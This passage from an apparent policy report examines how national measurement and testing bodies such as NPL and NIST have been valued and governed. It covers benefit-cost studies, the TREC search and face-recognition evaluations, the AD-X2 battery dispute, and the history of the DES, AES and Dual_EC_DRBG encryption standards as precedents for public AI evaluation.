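In the model, each pound of public money goes with £4.63 of private spending, mostly on product testing. Nayak and colleagues prefer to divide by public spending alone because they regard additional private investment as a success. That is reasonable for ranking uses of a fixed public budget, since the net benefit already accounts for private costs. However, the same laboratories over the same period can have a ratio of 13 or 3, depending on how private spending is counted.

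The model also implies a much lower return on expanding a measurement programme. Nayak and colleagues consider a 29 per cent larger budget and assume that the extra money would support more innovation but bring no further calibration benefit in the short term, because Britain's measurement infrastructure is close to saturation. On those assumptions, each additional pound yields a net social benefit of £1.13 at the average rate and £0.40 at the marginal rate. AI testing is presumably further from saturation, but the model provides no estimate for it.

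### Comparing industries

Another approach is to compare industries that use a lot of measurement with those that use little. Lambert (2010) did this in *Economic Impact of the National Measurement System*, using an index devised by the economist Paul Temple. The index scores 97 British industries from 0 to 6, with half the score based on the number of standards available to the industry and half on its use of scientific instruments. Temple found that a firm in an industry one point higher on the index was 2.4 percentage points more likely to introduce a new product, and Lambert found that its labour productivity was about 8 per cent higher.

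Lambert warns that one point may represent an unrealistically large increase in standards or instruments. A second regression in the results estimates the effect of each score separately. In it, productivity jumps between scores 2 and 3 and then stays roughly level up to 6, so a move from 3 to 4, one of Lambert's own examples of an 8 per cent gain, makes almost no difference. This pattern looks more like Swann's S-shaped curve than a steady climb. It may also arise because industries that buy many instruments are more productive for reasons that the regression's controls for sector and region do not capture.

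Lambert uses citations to estimate NPL's value in money. Over 35 years, researchers at British companies wrote about 63,000 papers, of which 310, or 0.5 per cent, cited work by NPL. Lambert assumes that the same share of all private research depends on NPL. Earlier research found that doubling innovative activity raises productivity by half, so NPL's contribution would be 0.25 per cent of productivity, worth about £275 million a year. This gives NPL far too much credit for each citation, because a company may cite a paper that it could have done without. The estimate also leaves out firms that use NPL's calibrations but never publish anything.

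Some economists compare whole economies over time instead. They count the documentary standards in force each year and estimate how output changes with that number, typically with an equation of this kind:

log(output) = a + α log(capital) + β log(labour) + γ log(standards)

The coefficient γ is the percentage by which output changes when the stock of standards grows by 1 per cent and capital and labour stay the same. Robertson and Swanepoel collected results from several international studies, in which a 1 per cent increase in standards was associated with a rise of 0.17 to 1 per cent in gross domestic product, 0.05 to 0.36 per cent in labour productivity, and 0.1 to 0.17 per cent in total factor productivity, the part of output that capital and labour do not explain. In a £2 trillion economy, the rise in gross domestic product would be worth £3.4 billion to £20 billion.

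These regressions are weak evidence for funding an institute. Standards and output both tend to grow over the decades, and prosperity may lead an industry to write more standards. Counting standards also gives the same weight to a minor revision as to the specification for a mobile network. Only a little over 30 per cent of British standards relate to measurement, according to Lambert, and public laboratories do only part of the work behind those.

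### Valuing single projects

NIST has regularly studied the effects of its projects since 1992, including in a 2018 study of an encryption standard. NIST (2009) lists 16 studies with an average benefit-cost ratio of 47, in a table that NIST has since updated. Five ratios above 100 account for most of that average, and two of the five are for the same technology, a way of controlling access to computer systems. The median is 8.5. The study closest to AI evaluation, on government tests of search engines, found a ratio of 5.

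Averaging benefit-cost ratios across projects gives small projects as much weight as large ones. According to NIST figures, a reference materials programme had a ratio of 21 and a net benefit of $49 million. A project on standards for exchanging product data had a ratio of only 8 but a net benefit of $180 million.

NIST chose projects that seemed to have had an effect on industry, and states that they were "not randomly selected". It still considers them a fair indicator, because they cover many technologies and include only the industries that received NIST's results directly. But covering many technologies does not remove the bias towards successful projects, so their average return is a poor guide to what the next project will achieve. A stricter test would compare the benefits of the successful projects with the cost of all the laboratory's work. The NPL model avoids this selection problem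 by valuing a whole programme, but it relies more heavily on theory.

*The Theory and Practice of Public-Sector R&D Economic Impact Analysis* (Link and Scott, 2012) reviews 17 NIST studies and describes two methods for such studies. The traditional method compares all the public and private investment in a technology with all the economic gains that follow. The counterfactual method compares NIST's costs with what companies would have had to spend to get the same technology without NIST, to test whether the government was the more efficient investor.

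Suppose NIST spends $2 million developing a test method, and ten companies would otherwise have spent $1 million each developing their own. The counterfactual ratio is $10 million divided by $2 million, or 5. But if some of those companies would actually have gone without the method rather than spend $1 million, they value it at less than that, so counting the full $1 million for each of them exaggerates the benefit.

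Most of the data come from surveys and interviews in which managers have to imagine what would have happened without the institute. British studies use the same method. Qureshi and colleagues report that 920 businesses attributed a total of £500 million in sales to innovations that would not have succeeded without the measurement laboratories. The managers have no way to check whether they are right, and some of those sales probably came at the expense of British competitors.

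Link and Scott consider the NIST estimates conservative because the studies usually leave out benefits they can't quantify, such as gains to customers further down the supply chain. These omissions lower the estimates, but generous assumptions about what companies would have done without NIST raise them, and nobody knows which effect is larger. Link and Scott also warn readers not to compare ratios between studies, since some include one stage of a supply chain and others three. The same differences make an average of 47 hard to interpret. They recommend collecting data from more companies while a project is running, so that future studies can give confidence intervals.

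The estimated return can depend heavily on which benefits the economist counts. In 2004, two instruments on a North Sea oil platform gave different density readings for the same oil. Britain's National Engineering Laboratory developed a better calibration method at a public cost of about £200,000. Lambert lists £500,000 in legal disputes avoided, £500,000 in private measurement projects no longer needed, and £2 million in additional petroleum tax. The ratio of benefits to cost is 5 without the tax and 15 with it. Lambert concedes that more accurate measurements could just as easily have reduced the tax.

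The private projects in that list weaken the case for public funding, because they imply that the oil companies would have paid for some of the work themselves. Swann's case for public money covers only projects that cost more than their direct users would gain. A study that counts only the direct users' gains will therefore make the best candidates for public money look as if they are not worth their cost. By the same logic, a very high return to the direct users raises the question of why they didn't pay for the work themselves.

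Lambert describes a lighting start-up that spent about £10,000 acting on advice from the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) about how to measure the temperature inside its lamps, and gained about £250,000. The company could have afforded the advice, but not the decades of research and equipment behind it.

The measurement institutes, or the government departments responsible for them, paid for most of these studies. Britain's measurement programme funded the model of its own value, and NIST says one purpose of its studies is to inform budget policymakers. This is a reason for caution, although many of the economists are from universities. Nayak and colleagues also published a spreadsheet with their formulas, so a sceptic can see how changing the assumptions affects the return.

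### A high return and a national advantage

None of these ratios measures a country's advantage over its rivals. In the invented example, if 60 per cent of the benefit goes abroad, the home country spends £45 million and gains £47 million, while foreign firms gain £70 million without paying anything. The programme is a good investment for the world, but the home country roughly breaks even and falls behind relative to other countries.

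Lambert's download figures indicate how widely measurement knowledge spreads. In the mid-2000s, British users downloaded about 2,200 documents a year from NPL's website, and users elsewhere downloaded about 10,000. Lambert takes the foreign interest as a sign that the information is valuable. The figures also suggest that most readers were outside Britain, which paid for the information, although download counts can't show where the economic benefit went.

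The NPL model comes closest to showing what a country gains from having its own institute, because it compares British laboratories with the foreign ones firms would otherwise use. Qureshi and colleagues report that measurement uncertainty would rise by about 3.1 per cent if British firms lost all access to precise calibrations. In the model, where firms can use foreign laboratories instead, it rises by only 1 per cent. Firms would therefore keep about two-thirds of the gain in precision if the British laboratories closed, and the £783 million is mainly the value of having a laboratory nearby. Dutch firms have the same convenience with VSL, so the figure does not show a British advantage over the Netherlands.

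The value of a national laboratory to its own country also depends on the cost of sending instruments abroad. An AI test method can be sent abroad as a file at almost no cost. If foreign institutes published their methods, few British firms would go without one. By the model's reasoning, a national AI testing centre would then be worth less to its own country than a national calibration laboratory. The centre would be worth more if other governments kept their methods secret.

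## US government tests of search engines and face recognition

The US government has tested other people's software since the 1980s and mostly shared its methods and results with anyone who wanted them. Its tests of search engines and face recognition are the closest precedents for publicly funded AI evaluation. Foreign organisations took part in both, so the tests offer some evidence of how much a country gains from letting rivals take part.

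### The common-task method

In the mid-1980s DARPA was paying several laboratories to develop speech recognition software. Their results were hard to compare, since a laboratory testing on its own recordings could get a low error rate just because its speakers were unusually clear or used few words. In autumn 1986 researchers in the programme discussed a common set of benchmark tests. The National Bureau of Standards, which became NIST in 1988, supplied the procedures. *Test Procedures for the March 1987 DARPA Benchmark Tests*, by Pallett of the Bureau, describes tests that used both recorded speech and people talking directly to the machines. DARPA lists Carnegie Mellon University, MIT, Texas Instruments and the small company Dragon Systems among the participants in the March 1987 workshop.

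This approach became known as the common-task method. The organisers give all participants the same data for developing their software, but hide a separate test set until the end so that nobody can tune a system to the answers. They score every system on one metric and publish the scores. For speech, the usual metric is the word error rate:

word error rate = (wrong words + missing words + added words) ÷ words spoken

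If a speaker says ten words and the software gets one wrong and leaves one out, the word error rate is 20 per cent. A single number makes it easy for a sponsor to see which approach works best, and publishing the results helps the losers learn from the winners. But developers have little reason to improve anything the metric doesn't measure, such as speed.

### How TREC judged search engines

In the late 1980s the computer scientist Gerard Salton tried to persuade DIALOG, a company that sold access to databases, to adopt statistical search methods. DIALOG hesitated because nobody had tested them on large collections of documents. The largest collection in common use for research held about 12,000 documents, according to *Economic Impact Assessment of NIST's Text REtrieval Conference (TREC) Program* (Rowe, Wood and colleagues, 2010). In 1991 Donna Harman of NIST finished a collection of about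 750,000 documents for a DARPA programme, and proposed sharing it with other researchers and holding a competition. The first Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) followed in 1992.

A spoken sentence has one correct transcript, but somebody has to decide which documents answer a search query. In a typical round, NIST's assessors wrote 50 search topics, according to UMBC's *Test Collections*, a university lecture on the method. Checking 750,000 documents against each topic would have taken 37.5 million decisions. TREC used a shortcut called pooling, which the British researchers Karen Spärck Jones and Keith van Rijsbergen had proposed in 1975 but could not get the money to try:

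1. Each participant's system searches the collection and ranks the documents it finds for a topic.
2. NIST takes the top 100 documents from each list and removes the duplicates.
3. Assessors, many of them former intelligence analysts, read the remaining documents and mark each one as relevant or not.
4. NIST treats every other document in the collection as irrelevant and scores the systems.

With 25 systems, the assessors would read at most 2,500 documents per topic, or a third of one per cent of the collection. But they would never see a relevant document that all 25 systems had missed, and a better system that found it later would get no credit. This problem shrinks as more kinds of system contribute to the pool, so TREC had a technical reason to welcome entrants from anywhere.

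The usual score was mean average precision. Precision is the share of retrieved documents that are relevant. If a topic has three relevant documents and a system ranks them first, third and sixth, its precision is 1/1 at the first relevant document, 2/3 at the second and 3/6 at the third, an average of 0.72. NIST then averaged these scores over all the topics. A system that ranked the same three documents lower would score less, which makes sense because people rarely read far down a list.

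The number of organisations participating in TREC grew from 25 in 1992 to 117 in 2005, then fell to 56 in 2008. Slightly over half of all participants were universities, in the United States and abroad, and a third were companies. NIST told participants not to advertise themselves as the best at TREC. It gave them early access to the papers, but anyone could read these after a few months, and outsiders could also obtain the test collections. NIST (2011) describes TREC research as precompetitive, meaning it comes before companies compete on products.

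### The return on TREC

NIST commissioned Rowe and colleagues to estimate what TREC was worth to the United States between 1991 and 2009. Earlier NIST studies had relied on researchers' estimates of how much labour a programme saved them, but many of TREC's users could not say what they would have done without it, and some thought they would have chosen different research. The economists therefore used contingent valuation, a survey technique in which people state how much they value something without a market price, such as clean air.

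The survey asked whether TREC had contributed at least a certain amount to the respondent's organisation. The amount went up after a "yes" and down after a "no", until the answer changed. For a company, the formula was roughly:

amount = ($200,000 + researchers × $146,000 × share) × years of use

The $200,000 was the approximate fee for joining a consortium that distributes language data, and the $146,000 was the annual cost of a researcher. The share started at 50 per cent. A company with ten researchers and five years of use would therefore first see about $4.7 million. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that this opening figure can influence the final answer.

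The US respondents reported benefits of $105 million. Adding an estimate for organisations that did not respond, in proportion to their research spending, raises the total to $153 million. The programme cost about $29 million, nearly all of it paid by government agencies, including NIST, DARPA, the National Security Agency and the Central Intelligence Agency. At a discount rate of 7 per cent, each dollar spent returned $3.35 counting only the reported benefits, or $5.07 including the estimate for organisations that did not respond.

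The lower figure assumes that organisations outside the survey gained nothing, which seems cautious, but it depends heavily on a few large companies. Thirteen respondents from US search and software companies gave values averaging $6.5 million, and the highest was $27.6 million. The economists also recruited respondents through TREC's mailing list, which probably attracted people who already favoured it. They counted participants' fees and travel as costs but not their working time, arguing that participants would have been doing research anyway. On the other hand, the return leaves out any benefit to people who simply use search engines.

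To estimate the benefit to users, the survey asked respondents to imagine running a 2009 search engine on a 1999 computer to search the web as it was in 1999. On average, they thought it would meet a user's need 215 per cent faster than a 1999 search engine, and credited TREC with 32 per cent of the improvement. Rowe and colleagues calculate that without TREC's share, Americans would have spent up to 3.15 billion more hours searching over the decade. They leave these hours out of the return because the percentages are highly subjective, and because people with worse search engines might have searched less.

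The 32 per cent figure is little more than an average of guesses by researchers who had used TREC. Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, wrote that TREC "revitalized research on information retrieval", but he told the economists that it mattered less to web search from the early 2000s, when its collections fell behind those of the search companies. His view conflicts with the figure, because most of the decade in question falls in that later period.

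Varian also described a case in which TREC's contribution to a product is easier to trace. In about 1994 Eric Brewer, a Berkeley professor looking for expertise in search, found a formula that William Cooper, a colleague who had just retired, had published at TREC. Brewer made it the basis of the search engine Inktomi. People outside the United States could have used the formula too, but Brewer heard of it by asking around on campus.

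### How much of TREC's value stayed in the United States

The survey included foreign organisations, although the main return excludes them. Respondents gave these average values for their whole period of using TREC:

| Type of organisation | United States | Other countries |
|---|---|---|
| All types | $1.61 million | $0.29 million |
| Search and software companies | $6.54 million | $0.32 million |
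| Universities and academic laboratories | $0.41 million | $0.33 million |

Multiplying the averages for all types by the number of respondents gives $119 million for the United States and $38 million for other countries. By this rough measure, about three-quarters of the reported value went to respondents in the United States, which paid for the programme, even though anyone could use it.

The US probably kept much of the benefit of TREC mainly because its search industry was large. American and foreign universities valued TREC almost equally, and researchers everywhere rated it about equally important to their own work. The large gap was between American and foreign companies, based on only 13 American and seven foreign respondents. The survey formula also suggested larger amounts to organisations with more researchers. A country without large search companies would have kept much less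 of the benefit of the same programme.

The United States also benefited from foreign participants, who built some of the test collections for TREC. The Australian National University assembled web pages, the University of Glasgow collected blogs, and the University of Waterloo in Canada built the collection for testing spam filters. Researchers in Europe, Japan and India adopted the method in their own competitions, which often focused on languages that mattered more to them than to American companies.

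### Sealed tests of face recognition

TREC's participants searched the documents on their own computers and sent NIST the results, whereas face recognition developers send NIST their software. Before entering a 2024 test on video, developers had to sign an agreement, build their software to a common specification, check it with a validation package and encrypt it, according to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024). NIST runs the software on images it withholds from developers. Withholding the images protects the people in them and stops developers from training on the test, which they can do with a published benchmark.

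The main programme was called the Face Recognition Vendor Test until 2023, when NIST renamed it the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation and moved some tasks to a separate programme. It runs continuously, and in most categories developers can enter new software every four months. The 2021 version of NIST's *Application and Agreement to Participate in the Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)* requires developers to accept that NIST will publish their results, including bad ones, under their names.

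Software that compares two photographs of faces can make a false match, accepting two different people as the same person, or a false non-match, failing to recognise that both photographs show one person. Making the software stricter reduces false matches but increases false non-matches, so NIST compares systems fairly by fixing the false match rate and measuring the false non-match rate. In 2020, with one false match allowed per million comparisons of visa photographs, the best software failed to recognise about three genuine pairs in 1,000, according to figures in the trade publication Biometric Update. *NIST facial recognition evaluations showcase accuracy gains, new developers*, also in Biometric Update, reported that match rates were still improving overall in July 2024.

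Those figures apply to photographs with controlled lighting and camera angles. Ben Su, a co-founder of AIH Technology, warned in 2020 that software advertised as 99 per cent accurate did worse on everyday pictures. A police force that wants to search blurred video from a street camera therefore can't rely on the visa results, even though NIST measured them carefully.

An overall error rate can also hide large differences between groups of people. In December 2019 NIST published a study of such differences, using more than 18 million images of over 8 million people. ExecutiveGov reported that the study covered 189 algorithms and found differences in most of them. In some cases, the software was 10 to 100 times as likely to misidentify Asian or African American people as it was to misidentify white people. In response, Bennie Thompson, who chaired the House Homeland Security Committee, asked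 the Department of Homeland Security to consider whether to stop using such algorithms. NIST published these results even though they were awkward for another part of the government, which is some reason to believe its other results.

NIST has no power over what anyone buys, but its test results influence buyers. The State Department chose software from the French company IDEMIA to screen passport applications, citing its accuracy in NIST's tests compared with other suppliers that were neither Chinese nor Russian. Biometric Update's *Little overlap between NIST facial recognition testing leaders and U.S. government providers* reports this choice and says the tests bring in customers for vendors. In March 2026, Biometric Update still considered NIST's face recognition tests the most influential in the world. That month's results included new software from companies in Vietnam and India and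 a strong result for the US company ROC, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

### Chinese and Russian companies at the top

In 2018 the five most accurate entrants in one of NIST's main face recognition rankings were all Chinese or Russian. The Chinese company YITU came first for the second year running, as Biometric Update's *YITU takes top spot on NIST Facial Recognition Vendor Test leaderboard* reported. Chinese suppliers and state media used the rankings as proof of their country's strength in face recognition.

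Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator, drafted a bill in 2019 to exclude Chinese, Russian, Iranian and North Korean companies, as well as those from other countries that consistently violate human rights. The South China Morning Post's *How the US plans to crack down on Chinese facial recognition tech* describes the draft, which the newspaper obtained through a freedom of information request. The newspaper also obtained an email in which a NIST official predicted that access by "foreign bad actors" would be a "recurring concern".

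Supporters of such a ban had a serious argument, because a high rank in a respected American test made Chinese face recognition easier to sell abroad. Dozens of countries had bought it, some of them for police cameras, and analysts in Washington feared that it was helping authoritarian governments. But one analyst warned that the United States would lose information and profits by cutting the link. A Chinese researcher said US restrictions were strengthening the view in China that the country had to rely on its own technology.

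Chinese companies were still taking part five years later. In early 2024 the Pentagon put YITU and another Chinese developer, Megvii, on a list of Chinese military companies, which barred them from competing for its contracts. That March, Megvii was tied for first place in NIST's rankings, according to ID Tech Wire's *Megvii, Middle Eastern Firms Crowd Top Rankings in NIST's Latest FRTE Report* (2024).

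These two decisions are compatible because the government can learn how well Megvii's software works without buying it. The State Department could likewise use NIST's results and still rule out Chinese suppliers. Banning Chinese companies from the tests would have left American buyers with a shorter list and no way to see how far the best permitted product trailed the best in the world. It would also have kept the US government from learning how good its rivals' surveillance software was.

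Letting foreign companies take part probably also made the rankings more credible abroad. The sealed test makes cheating difficult for every company, but a buyer in Asia could still have dismissed an American ranking that left out the strongest Chinese competitors. Chinese companies' enthusiasm for the test is only weak evidence that it was fair, since companies like to advertise tests they do well on. The steady arrival of developers from other countries is somewhat better evidence, because most of them can't expect to come first.

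The tests still had disadvantages for the United States, because they gave foreign developers free publicity and a free measurement service that could help them improve. In the 2024 video test, for example, NIST sent participants report cards between the first and second rounds. If this help became a security concern, NIST could give developers less detailed feedback and still publish their error rates.

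Official certification is harder to defend on these grounds. In July 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party (2025) asked the FBI to stop certifying biometric devices from Chinese companies with military links. The FBI had certified products from 32 Chinese companies, including the camera maker Hikvision. A certificate gives the seller an endorsement, but buyers learn from it only that the product meets a standard. Excluding a company from certification therefore loses much less information than excluding it from a ranking.

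NIST's tests of search engines and face recognition were both open to foreigners, yet American companies dominated web search while Chinese and Russian companies led for years in face recognition. Neither the tests' openness nor their location in the United States therefore explains which country's industry led. The reliable benefit to the United States of testing face recognition was better information for its own buyers, and excluding the strongest foreign companies would have reduced that information.

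## Political and security pressure on the US standards bureau, from battery additives to encryption

NIST published its 2019 findings on face recognition even though they were awkward for another part of the government. It faced stronger pressure in 1953, when it was the National Bureau of Standards. The Commerce Secretary dismissed its director after the bureau found a commercial battery additive worthless, and relented only when scientists protested. The military and the National Security Agency (NSA) exerted a different kind of pressure, because the bureau needed the money and expertise they provided.

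### The battery additive AD-X2

Lead–acid car batteries fail partly because crystals of lead sulphate build up on their plates. From the 1920s the bureau tested powders that sellers claimed would cure this, found them useless and told anyone who asked. In the late 1940s Jess Ritchie, a self-educated engineer from Oakland, California, began selling a new one called AD-X2. The bureau's chemists found that it was magnesium sulphate and sodium sulphate, the usual ingredients. But *Political currents* (Martin, 2025) describes Ritchie as a more formidable salesman than his predecessors. He collected testimonials and hired Merle Randall, a retired Berkeley chemist who had co-written a standard textbook. He also demanded that the bureau exempt AD-X2 from its general warning.

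The bureau handled Ritchie badly at first. Its policy was to test commercial products only when a government agency asked, according to NIST's *Testing Can Be Troublesome*. George Vinal, its battery specialist, refused Ritchie's requests under this policy, then quietly tested AD-X2 on two batteries in January 1949 and saw no reason to change his mind. That June he answered another request by citing the policy again, without mentioning his own test. He had also asked the National Better Business Bureau, a private body that published warnings about battery additives, whether the government should issue a new warning too. Ritchie was complaining that the government had condemned his product without a trial, and Vinal's secrecy made the complaint harder to answer.

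In 1950 the bureau ran formal tests for the Federal Trade Commission and again found no benefit. The Post Office relied on the bureau's work in February 1953 when it barred Ritchie's company from doing business by mail. Sinclair Weeks, the new Commerce Secretary, had chaired a company that used AD-X2 and liked it. He persuaded the postmaster general to suspend the order, and in late March one of his assistant secretaries asked the bureau's director, Allen Astin, to resign. Weeks said the bureau had ignored "the play of the market place". Besides testimonials, he cited field tests by the U.S. Testing Company and further tests at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, according to Physics Today.

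Scientific societies organised protests, and scores of the bureau's technical staff threatened to resign. On 17 April Weeks agreed to keep Astin on while the National Academy of Sciences investigated. Two weeks later the council of the American Physical Society declared that scientists must not shade their conclusions "under political or other pressures" (APS, 2024).

Astin still had to defend the tests to a Senate committee in June. Its chairman, Edward Thye, could not believe that thousands of businessmen kept buying a useless powder. The bureau's scientists explained that Ritchie's instructions told customers to clean the battery's posts, top up the fluid and charge it slowly, and that those steps can revive a weak battery without an additive. A laboratory can give the same care to treated and untreated batteries, so any difference must come from the powder. Astin argued generally for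 laboratory tests, but the senators thought a practical product should be tested in actual use. Martin adds that the bureau was inferring years of performance from short tests, using statistical methods that were new and hard to explain.

In October an academy committee called the bureau's tests "excellent" and agreed that AD-X2 was without merit, according to Physics Today's *Jeffries Committee Upholds NBS* (1953). But at about the same time, the Post Office cancelled its order against Ritchie's company, noting that the Senate committee regarded the question as open. The scientists had saved the bureau's independence, and Astin remained director until 1969, but they had not persuaded the government to act on the bureau's findings.

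### The Kelly committee and the weapons divisions

A second academy committee, under Mervin Kelly of Bell Telephone Laboratories, reviewed the whole bureau and worried more about its military work than about batteries. Other agencies, mainly the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, paid for about five-sixths of the bureau's programme in 1953, according to Physics Today's *The Kelly Committee*. Their funding had grown more than twentyfold in 15 years. Meanwhile, the work Congress funded directly, such as maintaining standards and measuring the properties of materials, had shrunk from 1,330 man-years in 1950 to 1,032 in 1952.

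According to the committee, the military programmes harmed the rest of the bureau. Secrecy rules restricted people's movements and created a poor environment for basic research. The new projects crowded the older laboratories. Promotion was faster on the military side, so experienced junior staff moved there, and the bureau often could not replace them even when it had the money. Two committee members visited Britain and found that the National Physical Laboratory had avoided the problem by keeping its military work smaller than its basic programmes.

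Kelly's committee recommended moving the work on guided missiles and proximity fuzes to the Department of Defense. On 27 September 1953 the bureau lost four divisions, with about 2,000 of its nearly 4,600 staff and more than half of its $50 million budget, according to NIST's *The Crucial Decade*. The bureau's own visiting committee had recommended the transfer in 1952, before Weeks took office, and Astin agreed with it, though the timing made it look like punishment for AD-X2.

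The committee wanted the bureau to keep some defence money. It found that non-weapons research for the military generally strengthened the basic programmes, and in some cases kept them alive. The High Voltage Laboratory, for example, had only $15,000 of direct funding in 1953 to cover staff and overheads. Lee DuBridge, a committee member, argued that the large sums from the military had hidden from Congress how short of money the basic work was. Congress was slow to respond even after the transfer. Other agencies were still giving the bureau more than three times as much as Congress did, and one congressman complained that legislators could not control an institution with so much outside income.

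The committee proposed dividing authority over product tests in a way that would have helped in the AD-X2 affair. The Commerce Secretary would decide general policy, including how to deal with other agencies, while the director alone would decide technical questions. Weeks could still have dismissed a director whose technical answers he disliked.

### The Data Encryption Standard

In the early 1970s a bank asked IBM to protect the messages between its cash machines and its central computer. Without encryption, a thief could record the message that authorised a payment and resend it until the machine was empty. IBM's solution became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the bureau adopted in 1977. DES scrambles a message 64 bits at a time with a secret 56-bit key.

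The NSA advised IBM on the design. The agency both protects government communications and spies on other people's, so it had reasons to want both strong and weak encryption. The bureau published the whole algorithm but not the reasons for its design. Many people suspected a hidden weakness in its eight S-boxes, the tables that replace each group of six bits with a group of four.

Coppersmith (1994), in *The Data Encryption Standard (DES) and its strength against attacks*, finally gave the reasons. Coppersmith was one of the IBM designers, and explains that the tables protected DES against differential cryptanalysis, an attack that the team already knew in 1974 but that academics published only around 1990. The attacker gets the target's machine to encrypt pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way. Before each table lookup, DES combines message bits with key bits using XOR, an operation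 that gives 1 if two bits differ and 0 if they match. For messages a and b and key k:

(a XOR k) XOR (b XOR k) = a XOR b

The key cancels out, so the attacker knows how the two inputs to a table differ without knowing the key. If the table usually turns that difference into one particular output difference, the attacker can predict how the difference will travel through the cipher. Pairs that follow the prediction reveal parts of the key.

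IBM chose the tables so that no input difference leads to the same output difference more than a quarter of the time. If the tables behave independently, a prediction that depends on 20 of them will be correct for at most about one in a trillion message pairs. Coppersmith considers the best published attack of this kind infeasible because it needs about 160 trillion chosen messages, all encrypted on the victim's own machine.

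IBM kept these reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed the attack and weakened the US lead over other countries in cryptography. The secrecy preserved that lead for about 16 years. Ordinary users of DES were protected from the attack throughout, but could not know it.

The NSA's contribution to this protection is less certain. Coppersmith credits the IBM team and describes the agency as a technical adviser. An encyclopedia article in the digital library SolarSPELL quotes an account that gives the NSA more credit, in which it helped strengthen the S-boxes. In the same account, the agency tried to cut the key from 64 bits to 48, and the two sides settled on 56.

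Each bit removed from a key halves the time it takes to try every possibility. In 1999, a network of almost 100,000 computers found a DES key in 22 hours and 15 minutes, according to *The Economic Impacts of the Advanced Encryption Standard, 1996-2017* (Leech, Ferris and Scott, 2018). At that speed, a comparable search would have taken about five minutes for a 48-bit key and nearly eight months for a 64-bit key. If the quoted account is right, the NSA made DES harder to break by clever methods but easier to break by brute force.

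The bureau sought outside opinions before adopting DES, including at a workshop in September 1976 reported by Branstad, Gait and Katzke. Congress also looked into the allegations of improper NSA influence. But *Involvement of NSA in the Development of the Data Encryption Standard* (1978), from the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, is only the unclassified summary of a classified study, so sceptical cryptographers could not check its evidence.

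### An open competition for AES

By the mid-1990s NIST needed a replacement for DES, and in 1997 it invited anyone in the world to propose one. The algorithm had to be public, be royalty-free and support keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits. NIST received 21 entries and accepted 15, from countries including Japan, France, Costa Rica and Australia. The entrants and other cryptographers then spent two years looking for flaws in them, with public conferences in California and Rome.

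In 2000 NIST chose Rijndael, a cipher designed by the Belgian researchers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, which became the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) the following year. NIST's evaluators had rated Rijndael's security margin as "adequate" and those of three other finalists as "high", but Rijndael was fast and needed little memory. The choice might have aroused suspicion if NIST had made it in private, but NIST published its reasoning, and the losing teams had good reason to point out mistakes.

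The NSA helped develop AES and later approved its 256-bit version for top-secret information. European and Japanese governments also include AES on their lists of recommended algorithms. The cipher was designed abroad, and an American institute made it available free of charge to its own country and its rivals.

Leech and colleagues estimated what this was worth to the United States. They asked organisations what they would have spent if NIST had not run the programme, for example on slower encryption, on making incompatible systems work together, or on dealing with extra data breaches. Of 169 respondents, 74 gave enough figures to calculate a benefit. Leech and colleagues then extended the result in two stages:

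| Who is included | Benefit-cost ratio |
|---|---|
| The 74 respondents with usable figures | 29 |
| All 169 respondents | 70 |
| Seven sectors of the US economy | 1,976 |

The last row corresponds to the $250 billion that NIST announced as a minimum. The security expert Bruce Schneier wrote in *AES Resulted in a $250-Billion Economic Benefit* (2018) that he had "no idea how to even begin to assess" the study. The study's main weakness is in the second stage, which assumes that benefits rise in proportion to employment. In health care, 13 respondents with 0.45 per cent of the sector's workers had estimated benefits of $555 million. Dividing that by 0.0045 gives $124 billion for the sector, or half of the national total.

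In the information sector, by contrast, the respondents employed 58 per cent of all workers, and the estimate for the whole sector was only $1.9 billion. The figures imply that AES was worth nine times as much per employee to health care organisations as to software and telecommunications companies, which is hard to believe. One likely cause is that the first stage estimated missing benefits from an organisation's industry and type but not its size. A small hospital could therefore be assigned a large organisation's benefit, which the second stage multiplied. The total also includes interest at 7 per cent a year, so a dollar saved in 1998 counts as $3.62.

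The ratio of 29 is much more credible, although it too depends on guesses about what would have happened without AES. About half of those who answered a question about this thought different industry groups would have adopted different algorithms, while 19 per cent expected industry to agree on another strong one. The study does not compare an open competition with a closed one, so it can't show how much of the benefit came from trust. Fifteen suppliers attributed some of their sales growth to the larger international market that AES created. This is evidence of a gain for American firms, but their foreign competitors could sell AES products too.

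### Dual_EC_DRBG and the 2014 review

While NIST was running the AES competition, its staff were also helping an industry committee write a standard for random-number generators, which encryption software uses to create keys that nobody can guess. The NSA contributed a generator called Dual_EC_DRBG, which depends on fixed constants. Cryptographers on the project noticed that whoever chose the constants might have kept a secret that let them predict the output, and therefore the keys. They also found that the output was slightly biased.

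*NIST Cryptographic Standards and Guidelines Development Process* (2014), a report by NIST's Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology, includes NIST's explanation of its decisions. NIST added a method for generating new constants, but still recommended the originals and required them in any product that sought its certification. The Defense Department was already using the algorithm, and NIST's staff thought a backdoor unlikely. The staff were experts in another branch of cryptography and had concentrated on other generators. They later admitted that they should have asked whether to standardise an algorithm that could contain a backdoor, rather than whether this one did. Correcting the algorithm's bias would also have made a backdoor impractical to use.

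More than 50 certified products included the generator, and some versions of a well-known software library from the company RSA used it by default. In September 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden turned the old suspicion into a scandal. FCW's *Panel recommends NIST declare independence from NSA* (2014) reported that NIST withdrew its support for the algorithm in April 2014. NIST's reputation suffered without the review needing to establish that the NSA had planted a backdoor.

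The advisory committee, drawing on seven outside experts, told NIST to hire more cryptographers so that it could judge the NSA's advice and reject it when necessary. It also called for better records, more involvement from outside researchers, and open competitions where appropriate. NIST had acknowledged that some of the NSA's comments on draft standards never entered the public record, and that the NSA's clearance process sometimes kept NSA contributors anonymous. Even during the review, the NSA had to clear its correspondence with NIST before the outside experts could see it.

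A 2002 law requires NIST to consult other agencies, including the NSA. The advisory committee asked NIST's managers to seek changes to any such requirement that prevented independent work. The campaign group Access Now thought this too weak and wanted complete independence, arguing that an agency that conducts surveillance has a conflict of interest. But NIST would then lose access to the kind of expertise that may have strengthened DES. According to NIST, it kept working with the NSA, began to require acknowledgement of the NSA's contributions, and finalised new procedures in March 2016.

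### Whether secrecy costs trust

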